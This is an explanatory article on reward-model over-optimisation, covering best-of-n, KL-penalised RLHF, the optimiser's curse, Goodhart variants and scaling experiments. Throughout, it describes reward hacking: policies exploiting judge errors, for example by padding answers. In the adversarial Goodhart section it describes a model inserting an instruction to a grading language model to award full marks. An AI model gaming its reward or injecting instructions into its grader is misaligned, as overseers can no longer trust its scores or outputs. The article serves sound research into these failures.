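# Over-optimisation of learned judges, and how much error different designs tolerate

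## Learned judges and two ways of using them

A learned judge is a model that has learned from examples to score how good something is, such as a summary, a chat reply, a robot's movement or a plan. Engineers build one when they can recognise a good result but cannot write down a rule for identifying it. The most common kind is the reward model, which learns from people's comparisons between outputs and gives each new output a single score. Other kinds include classifiers, which learn from items that someone has labelled right or wrong, and general-purpose language models that developers prompt to grade outputs.

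Once the judge exists, an AI system can search for whatever output scores highest. The judge's score is the proxy score, and the true value is how good the output is by the designers' own standard. The two usually rise together at first, but if the system searches hard enough, the proxy score can keep rising while the true value falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. They disagree about how accurate a judge must be before anyone can safely maximise its score, and about what to do with a judge that isn't accurate enough.

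The underlying idea is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, which is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law and notes that its importance depends on how much optimising power someone applies to the proxy.

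### Training a judge from comparisons

The standard method for training a reward model starts with people comparing pairs of outputs. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) was an early full version of this method. The researchers took Reddit posts, collected several short summaries of each, and paid labellers to pick the better of two. They released about 65,000 of these comparisons. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had already applied the same idea to short video clips of an agent's behaviour, with a person choosing the clip they preferred.

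A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these choices into scores. It supposes that each output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If summary A scores 2 and summary B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller picks A. A gap of 3 would give 95%, and a gap of 0 would give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these chances, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero after training by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

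Training fits the scores to the labellers' choices. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. It scores both members of a pair, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's actual choice. If the model scored the chosen summary 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss would be −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, it would be about 1.31. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all the pairs. This pushes the scores far apart where labellers nearly always agree, but where they split 73 to 27, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1. The formula thus allows for labellers' mistakes, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats it as a model of how a noisy labeller produces answers.

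The result is a proxy for several reasons, and the first is that labellers don't always make the choices the researchers would. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work, yet the labellers agreed with the researchers on only 77% of a sample of comparisons. A reward model that reproduced every one of those choices would still have contradicted the researchers on nearly a quarter of the pairs. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so their own standard was also imprecise.

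A second reason is that the score reduces many qualities to one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) base their whole account in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* on this loss of information, which can leave a valid proof and a fabricated argument with the same score. They define the "proxy gap" as an output's true value minus its proxy score. They say this gap also affects judges that don't use human preferences. An AI grader has its own blind spots, and an automatic check of a mathematical answer gives full marks to a lucky guess.

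The comparisons also cover only outputs that people or existing models have already produced, so the training loss doesn't constrain the score for very different outputs. This would matter less if the judge only had to compare similar outputs. But according to the 2023 survey, developers fit the reward model to comparisons and then use it to train an agent, and that mismatch can lead to worse behaviour than the fit to the comparisons would suggest.

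### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Both of the usual optimisers start from a base policy, the distribution of behaviour before any optimisation against the judge. The base policy is normally a language model trained to imitate good examples.

Best-of-n is the simpler of the two. The base policy produces n outputs for the same prompt, the judge scores them all, and the system keeps the top scorer. The model's weights never change. A single draw lands in the judge's top 1% of outputs one time in a hundred, the best of 16 draws about 15% of the time, and the best of 1,000 almost always. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the probability that best-of-n returns a given output is exactly F^n − G^n, where F is the chance that one draw scores no higher than that output and G is the chance that one draw scores strictly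 lower.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes an output, the judge scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The whole procedure, from comparisons to reward model to trained policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised into 2026), InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

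Best-of-n can return only an output that the base policy produced within n attempts, so it stays close to that policy. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate, and a long run can produce outputs that the base policy would almost never have written.

Developers accept the risks because moderate optimisation against a judge works well. In the summarisation experiments, a 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained against the reward model, and people preferred its summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

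### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To say how hard a system has optimised, researchers usually measure how far its behaviour has moved from the base policy. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy P and a base policy Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. In words: take an output from the new policy, compute the logarithm of how much more probable it has become, and average over outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

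If a base policy gives polite and curt replies equally often, and an optimised one is polite 90% of the time, the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the base is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance". It grows quickly when the new policy often produces outputs that the base policy hardly ever did. An output that goes from one chance in a million to one in two contributes about 6.6 nats by itself.

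For best-of-n there is a short formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If no two outputs tie and each single output is very improbable, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base policy follows from ranking the base policy's outputs by proxy score. Let u be an output's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. For one draw, u is uniformly distributed, and for the best of n draws it has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n outputs, or log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

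With n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. With n = 1,000, it gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went up to n = 60,000, which is only about 10 nats. Once n is large, each doubling adds roughly 0.7 nats, so it can take many samples to reach a divergence that looks modest.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by another route. The counterexample from Beirami and colleagues is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. At n = 1,000, the formula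 overstates the divergence more than eightfold. They also showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. The formula is therefore nearly right for long texts, where any particular wording is extremely improbable, but it can be far too high for one-word answers.

More seriously, KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation pressure between two methods, although it is a fair one within a single method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a policy much further than best-of-n does for a comparable effect on the scores. In their reinforcement learning runs without any explicit restraint, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows roughly with the logarithm of n. A policy can also drift in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the true value,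 and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot.

### Maximise the judge, or restrain the search

Given a judge and an optimiser, a designer can put their trust in one of two places.

One design specifies the desired good and maximises it. The search is unrestrained, so safety depends on the judge capturing everything that matters. If the search can reach an exploit, meaning a bad output that the judge scores very highly, a strong enough search will tend to return it. Work on this design focuses on improving the judge through more comparisons, better labellers and larger models. The design is appealing because no value is wasted if the judge is right.

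The other design assumes that the judge is flawed and limits the damage. Developers can limit how hard the system optimises by capping n, penalising movement away from the base policy, or having the system pick at random among the high scorers instead of taking the top one. They can also limit what the judge decides, for instance by letting it veto options but not choose between them. If a limit ties behaviour to a base policy, developers are relying partly on that policy instead of the judge, and the policy's flaws tend to stay in the system.

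Most deployed training mixes the two. The usual objective in RLHF is

average proxy score − β × KL(new policy‖base policy)

where β is a number that the developer chooses. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use such a penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for theirs. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs near those that the reward model saw in training, where its scores deserve more trust. The first half of the objective belongs to the maximising design and the second half to the restraining one, with β setting the proportions.

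The objective has an exact solution, which shows how much β matters. The best policy multiplies the base policy's probability for each output by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose two replies are equally likely under the base policy and have scores of 2 and 1. Under the optimised policy, the higher-scoring reply is only 1.1 times as likely as the other at β = 10 and 2.7 times as likely at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000 times as likely, so the policy is, for practical purposes, maximising the score.

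Some developers have dropped the penalty altogether. Lambert lists several models trained to reason at length without it, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1. He explains that training runs had grown longer, while the rewards, which in this kind of training come largely from checking answers, had become less prone to over-optimisation. Developers also wanted to give the models more room to explore. Without the penalty, training depends more heavily on the judge being reliable. Wang and colleagues would call that risky, since a check on the final answer does not cover how the model reached it. Dropping the penalty is easier to defend for a mathematics problem with a known solution than for a chat reply, where no such check exists.

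A very large β makes nearly any error in the judge harmless, but it also gives up nearly all of the improvement that the judge could have brought. A β of zero keeps all of that potential improvement and leaves the design fully exposed to the judge's errors. For values in between, and for other kinds of restraint, a designer has to ask which errors in the judge the design tolerates and how much true value it gives up in exchange.

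## How selection magnifies a judge's errors

A judge can be right on average and still overrate the output it ranks first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in decision analysis, where someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The paper assumes that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for any given option average zero over repeated estimates. The winning estimate is still too high on average, because an option is more likely to win when its value is overestimated.

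### The optimiser's curse

Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With four options the average is 1.03, with ten it is 1.54, and with 1,000 it is about 3.24. Anyone who trusts the highest estimate should therefore expect to be disappointed, and more so the more options they compare.

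*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that doesn't require errors to be normally distributed. It compares the winner with the option that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large as the error on the truly best option. That error averages zero, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more.

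The effect shrinks when the options clearly differ. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. (The original article gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures because of an error in their simulation.) Errors that the options share also do less harm. If a reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the same answer still ranks highest.

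Gao and colleagues give an example using a small reward model, whose rating is the proxy score, and a much larger "gold" reward model that stands in for true value. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But a single question is noisy evidence. The highest out of 30,000, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55.

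If all the options are equally good, the chooser loses nothing by picking the most overestimated one. Losses become possible when the estimates are less reliable for the worse options. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online reference article on AI alignment, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased, yet one of the bad actions gets the highest estimate about 90% of the time. The chosen action's true value averages about −17, compared with −5 for picking at random.

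### When noise only slows progress

Gao and colleagues worked out a case in which selection on a noisy score keeps helping. Write the proxy score as V + X, where V is the true value and X is the judge's error. If V and X are independent and both normal, then

E[V | score = s] = E[V] + (s − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where E means the average and Var the variance. In words, selection pressure splits between value and noise in proportion to their variances. If the two variances are equal and the error averages zero, an output that scores 3 points above average is on average 1.5 points better than average. If the error has nine times the variance of the value, the figure drops to 0.3. It never reaches zero, so a higher score always means a higher expected true value. The formula also holds approximately for an independent error of any shape, provided that the error stays within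 a narrow range.

This kind of noise wastes effort. When the noise and the true values have equal variance, the output the judge scores highest out of 1,000 has an average true value about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect judge would reach the same level with about 55 outputs, and would reach 3.24 standard deviations with 1,000.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's Law*, describe a complication in the normal case that they call "benign" Goodhart. As the minimum score for selecting outputs rises, the correlation between score and true value among the selected outputs falls towards zero, even while their average true value keeps rising. If a judge can no longer rank the very best outputs, that alone is therefore not evidence that further optimisation is harmful.

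But Gao and colleagues saw true value fall in their experiments. They concluded that either the noise violated their formula's assumptions or another kind of failure caused the drop.

### Light and heavy tails

The assumed shape of the error distribution can be wrong. An error X is heavy-tailed if P(X > x), the probability that it exceeds x, falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Formally, e^(ax) × P(X > x) must grow without limit as x increases, for every positive a. The normal distribution has light tails, while the lognormal and Student's t distributions have heavy ones.

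*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about what happens as a system raises t, the score above which it accepts any output. Both assume that the error X is independent of the true value V, and that V has a finite average.

Their Theorem 6 covers light tails. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0 and V has no upper bound, then

E[V | X + V > t] → ∞

Theorem 5 covers heavy tails. It requires the error to be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed: for large x, the sum of two independent errors exceeds x about twice as often as a single error does. It also requires the tail of V to be clearly lighter than that of X, in the sense that t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p greater than 1. Then

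E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

If the judge's errors are light-tailed, strict enough selection can achieve arbitrarily high true value. If they are heavy-tailed, the selected outputs end up no better on average than a random output from the base policy, despite their very high scores. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart and prove related results for policies trained under a KL penalty.

Comparing an output worth 1 with an output worth 0 shows the reason for the difference. To clear a bar of 10, the better output needs an error above 9 and the worse one needs an error above 10. If the error is standard normal, the better output clears the bar about 15,000 times as often. If the chance of an error above x is instead 1/x², the better output clears the bar only 1.23 times as often, and 1.02 times as often at a bar of 100. In this second case, true value hardly affects which outputs pass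 once the bar is high enough. An exponential tail falls between the two theorems, because the better output's relative advantage is the same at any high bar.

These results describe limits, so Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. In most runs they gave the true value twice the error's standard deviation, so that the judge would look fairly good under light selection. With normal error, true value rose throughout. With lognormal or Student's t error, it rose and then fell, and in five of the six combinations the decline began around 100 to 1,000 draws. With the Lévy distribution, an even heavier-tailed error, true value never rose noticeably.

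Best-of-n has some natural protection against over-optimisation. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the average proxy score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The class excludes the heaviest tails, including those of the lognormal and Student's t distributions in the simulation.

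### Errors that depend on the true value

The independence assumption is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues think real judges violate it, and suspect that this violation explains the falling curves Gao and colleagues found better than heavy tails do.

Kwa and colleagues give a small example in which the error is light-tailed and unbiased at every level of true value. True value is standard normal, and the judge scores every output perfectly unless its true value lies between −1 and 1, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. A true value above 6 has a chance of about one in a billion, whereas an error above 5 occurs in about one of every 160 of these mediocre outputs. Very high scores therefore come almost entirely from mediocre outputs. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the expected true value at 0. That seems to be a slip, since with a normal tail the better outputs inside the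 band are more likely to get very high scores, which pushes the limit to 1. Their point still holds, because the score can rise without limit while the expected true value stays mediocre.

Something similar happens with problems that have right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose that the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers are more spread out, extra samples first help and then harm. With enough samples the chance of returning a correct answer goes to zero. The incorrect side catches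 up at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 7 samples if the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.5, but at about 3,000 if it is 1.25. Yano and colleagues warn that n* marks a rough scale and not the exact best n, but the example shows that a safe n would be hard to guess from a judge's average behaviour. How often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one determines whether a second sample helps, but by the thousandth sample the benefit depends on the tails of the score distributions.

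El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Theorem 5 gives the weak form, since in the limit selection leaves true value where it started. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case of the strong form by making large errors more likely when true value is low. True value in their example averages 1 and cannot fall below 0. In one version, outputs that score above a high bar m have an average true value of about 1/m², so selection drives true value towards its minimum of 0 as m rises. A lighter tail makes true value fall faster in this example, to about 1/m³ in the next lighter version. The link between the error and the true value can therefore matter as much as how heavy the tail is.

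### The four kinds of Goodhart effect

A designer needs to know where a judge's errors come from as well as their mathematical form. Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by their source, and several of these effects can occur in a single judge at once.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Selecting for a high score also selects for whatever separates the score from the goal. For instance, a few careless choices by labellers might lead a reward model to give a stock phrase a small undeserved bonus, and best-of-n would then return that phrase too often. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. If it were the only effect, and the noise were of the kind the variance formula covers, true value would still rise.

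Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches outputs unlike those the judge was trained on. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better at any length, and a policy optimised against it will then write far too much. They had seen policies do this in other experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. Either the judge has learned too simple a rule, which happened to fit the ordinary range, or the relationship it learned changes at the extremes.

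Causal Goodhart occurs when a policy changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Suppose informative answers tend to be both long and good. Length then predicts quality, and a reward model may use it to score answers. Padding an answer makes it longer but no more informative, so the score rises and the quality doesn't. The reward model may have described its training data accurately, but length stops predicting quality when the policy increases it directly.

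Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that has its own goals and exploits the measure because it knows someone is selecting on it. For example, a model that realised a language model was grading its work could include in its answer an instruction to award full marks. Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 models to be capable of this, and warned that the regularities they had measured might break down once models became capable of it.

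Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true value mainly to the extremal kind, though they did not test the four kinds separately. Their interpretation is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' explanation, because outputs far outside the training range could easily combine high error with low value.

### Goodhart's Curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's Curse. Suppose a powerful agent maximises a proxy U, which its designers hoped would match their true values V. According to Arbital, the agent will in effect seek out the places where U exceeds V. This requires no hostile intent, because very high values of U are more common where U is wrong. A more capable agent searches a larger space, so it should find smaller and rarer flaws.

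Smith and Winkler proposed correcting the scores with a Bayesian method, which combines each estimate with a prior expectation and so discounts very high estimates. If the prior and the assumed error sizes are right, the disappointment disappears. Ben-Haim questions where anyone would get those distributions. Arbital argues that a wide enough search would find the flaws in the prior as well.

Arbital concedes that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which the Curse applies, and it credits Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample. If the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, as in the variance formula, picking the highest proxy score is still the best way to get a high true value. A commenter on the article suggests that this case might be a poor guide to neural networks, because two correlated numbers leave an optimiser nothing to manipulate,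 whereas a long text or a large image can vary in so many ways that some variation will probably fool the judge. According to the later theorems, which supply part of the missing conditions, maximising an imperfect proxy becomes self-defeating when the largest errors are more common than the largest values, or when those errors are concentrated in bad outputs.

### A rare exploit under best-of-n

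A judge can have this second fault and still look accurate on ordinary outputs. Suppose that 99.9% of the base policy's outputs have true values drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the judge scores them all correctly. The other 0.1% are exploits, with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −20. The judge overrates outputs by only 0.03 points on average and ranks nearly every pair correctly.

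An ordinary output has practically no chance of scoring above 10, so best-of-n returns an exploit whenever the n draws contain one. The chance that they contain none is 0.999^n. In that case the result is the best of n ordinary outputs, whose average value is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Call that maximum M(n). The expected true value is

0.999^n × M(n) − 20 × (1 − 0.999^n)

For the three sample sizes, the sums are:

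- n = 20: 0.9802 × 1.867 − 20 × 0.0198 = 1.830 − 0.396 = 1.43
- n = 100: 0.9048 × 2.508 − 20 × 0.0952 = 2.269 − 1.904 = 0.36
- n = 1,000: 0.3677 × 3.241 − 20 × 0.6323 = 1.192 − 12.646 = −11.45

Replacing −20 with 10 in the same sum gives the expected proxy score.

| n | Chance of returning an exploit | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
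| 100 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 7.5 | −11.5 |

The expected true value peaks at n = 20. One more draw there raises the average value of the best ordinary output by about 0.022, but it also adds roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of replacing an output worth about 2 with one worth −20, which lowers the expected value by about the same amount. Beyond 20 draws, the gain from each extra draw keeps shrinking while the added risk stays nearly the same for some time. The expected true value falls back to zero by about n = 120 and eventually approaches −20. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

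The judge's error in this example never exceeds 30, so it is not heavy-tailed in the formal sense. The damage occurs because the judge errs only on very bad outputs, and those errors are large.

Milder exploits produce the same pattern. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a generator with three possible outputs. Two have a probability of 49% each, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest reward. A single draw has an average acceptability of 0.74. Applying best-of-n to these numbers raises the average to 0.84 at n = 4 but lowers it to 0.47 at n = 100.

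Making exploits rarer helps, but how much depends on n. In the earlier example, if one output in a million were an exploit, best-of-1,000 would have an expected true value of about 3.2, almost as good as with a perfect judge. With a million draws, the expected true value would be about −11.

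## What experiments on over-optimisation found

An experiment on over-optimisation has to measure the true value of outputs at many levels of optimisation pressure, and collecting enough human ratings to do this is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided that cost by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

### The gold-model experiment

Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the language model against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and reinforcement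 learning in others. Answers were easy to score with the gold model, so the researchers could track true value, as the gold model defined it, throughout.

Under both optimisers the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found a curve for each optimiser. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and shift the gold scores so that the base policy averages zero. The gold score R is then

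best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both curves, α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the climb weakens as d grows. Both values depend on the optimiser and the judge. Gao and colleagues link each coefficient to a kind of Goodhart effect. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, and the amount by which its slope exceeds α reflects value lost to ordinary noise. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart effects.

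The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats. Best-of-n reaches it at about n = 150, where the gain is 1. The gain falls to 0.66 by n = 60,000 and would reach zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. For any coefficients, best-of-n would lose its whole gain at four times the divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning the multiple is e², or about 7.4, so the decline is more gradual.

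The best-of-n curve has unusually good support. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000 before they ran the experiment with n = 60,000, and the results matched the prediction. The reinforcement learning curve has weaker support. They settled on it after trying several others. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the base policy. They never found a satisfactory curve for the proxy score, which is a problem for developers because they usually have only that score.

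### Larger judges, more data and larger policies

Larger judges withstood more optimisation. β fell smoothly as judges grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of their parameter count. In the reinforcement learning runs a single value of α fitted every judge, so the benefit of a larger judge appeared entirely in β. The peak in those runs is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small fall in β moves it a long way. With α = 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d² = 7.4 nats to 20 nats and raises the gain there from about 1.4 to 1.8.

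More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, judges of every size did barely better than random guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Adding new comparisons helped far more than repeating old ones. Averaged over judge sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons. Larger judges needed almost as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI and might be peculiar to their set-up.

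Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit a judge faster, though they had expected it to. They optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small judge. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The result was similar with a much larger judge. This is weak evidence that more capable policies don't exploit a judge more, because two sizes are too few to establish a trend and both models are tiny by current standards.

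The choice of optimiser made less difference than it appears to when methods are compared by KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence and had much the same effect as stopping the run early.

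### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence from the base policy that the developer allows, the attainable gain in true value grows roughly as

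√( min{log M, K} )

They derive it from a simple model. Imagine a large stock of possible responses, each with a true value drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. Nobody knows the true values when choosing which M pairs to compare, and the base policy doesn't depend on them either, so its responses are average. For any policy that uses the comparisons and stays within the budget, the model implies

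gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} )

The proof sets two separate ceilings, one from the budget and one from the data.

The budget calculation uses the fact that the true value of a response picked by the base policy is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. By a standard inequality for KL divergence, a policy K nats from the base policy can raise the average true value by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

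The data consist of M comparisons, which involve at most 2M different responses. The comparisons carry no information about other responses, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. A policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant compared responses, of which there are at most 2pM on average. The best of N normal draws beats the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. Allowing for the chance that no good option is available, the same calculation shows that the policy's average gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

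Both ceilings apply, so the lower one sets the limit. The proof holds however the judge learns from the comparisons, so within this model no training method could beat the bound. Aouad and colleagues also describe a scheme that picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair. When M and K are large, this scheme gets within a factor of about √2 of the bound. Random mistakes in the labels change the law's constants but not its form.

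If data is the limit, adding more increases the gain very slowly. Doubling √(log M) requires quadrupling log M, which means raising M to its fourth power. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion to double the gain. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range in the experiments, would raise the ceiling by only about 40% if p is ignored. The law also implies that the budget should grow in step with log M. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, or roughly ten times as many samples in best-of-n.

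To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxy judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired these into 300,000 comparisons. They trained the judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts. For each trained judge, they recorded the highest average gold gain at any n.

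For the smallest judge, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of KL-penalised training, and the fit was slightly looser when they randomly reversed a third of the labels.

The results clearly rule out fast growth, but they don't establish the fourth-power rule. For the smallest judge, a curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, statistically indistinguishable from the 99.2% for √(log M), and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger judges, √(log M) fitted better when the labels were free of noise. If gains followed log M, doubling them would take the square of the data instead of the fourth power. All the fitted curves included a free constant, so they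 test the shape of the growth but not exactly how much data it takes to double the gains.

These results also don't show how far true value falls after the peak. Aouad and colleagues fitted their law to the peaks alone. Their model predicts that true value levels off with an ideal judge, one that scores each response at its expected true value given the comparisons. With such a judge, extra budget neither raises nor lowers true value once it reaches the data ceiling. True value falls only if the judge overrates some outputs relative to what its data justify. The gold scores in the 2022 experiments did fall, so those judges evidently overrated some outputs in this way.

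### Preference training without a separate judge

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is complicated, and many developers now use methods that go straight from comparisons to a policy. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective and solves it for the score. With P as the optimised policy, Q as the base policy and β once more as the weight of the penalty, this gives

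score(y) = β × log( P(y) / Q(y) ) + a constant for each prompt

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the reward model's score and trains the policy to fit the comparisons. The policy's own probabilities imply a score for every output, without a separate judge.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that this did not prevent over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation comparisons, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each. GPT-4 then judged how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

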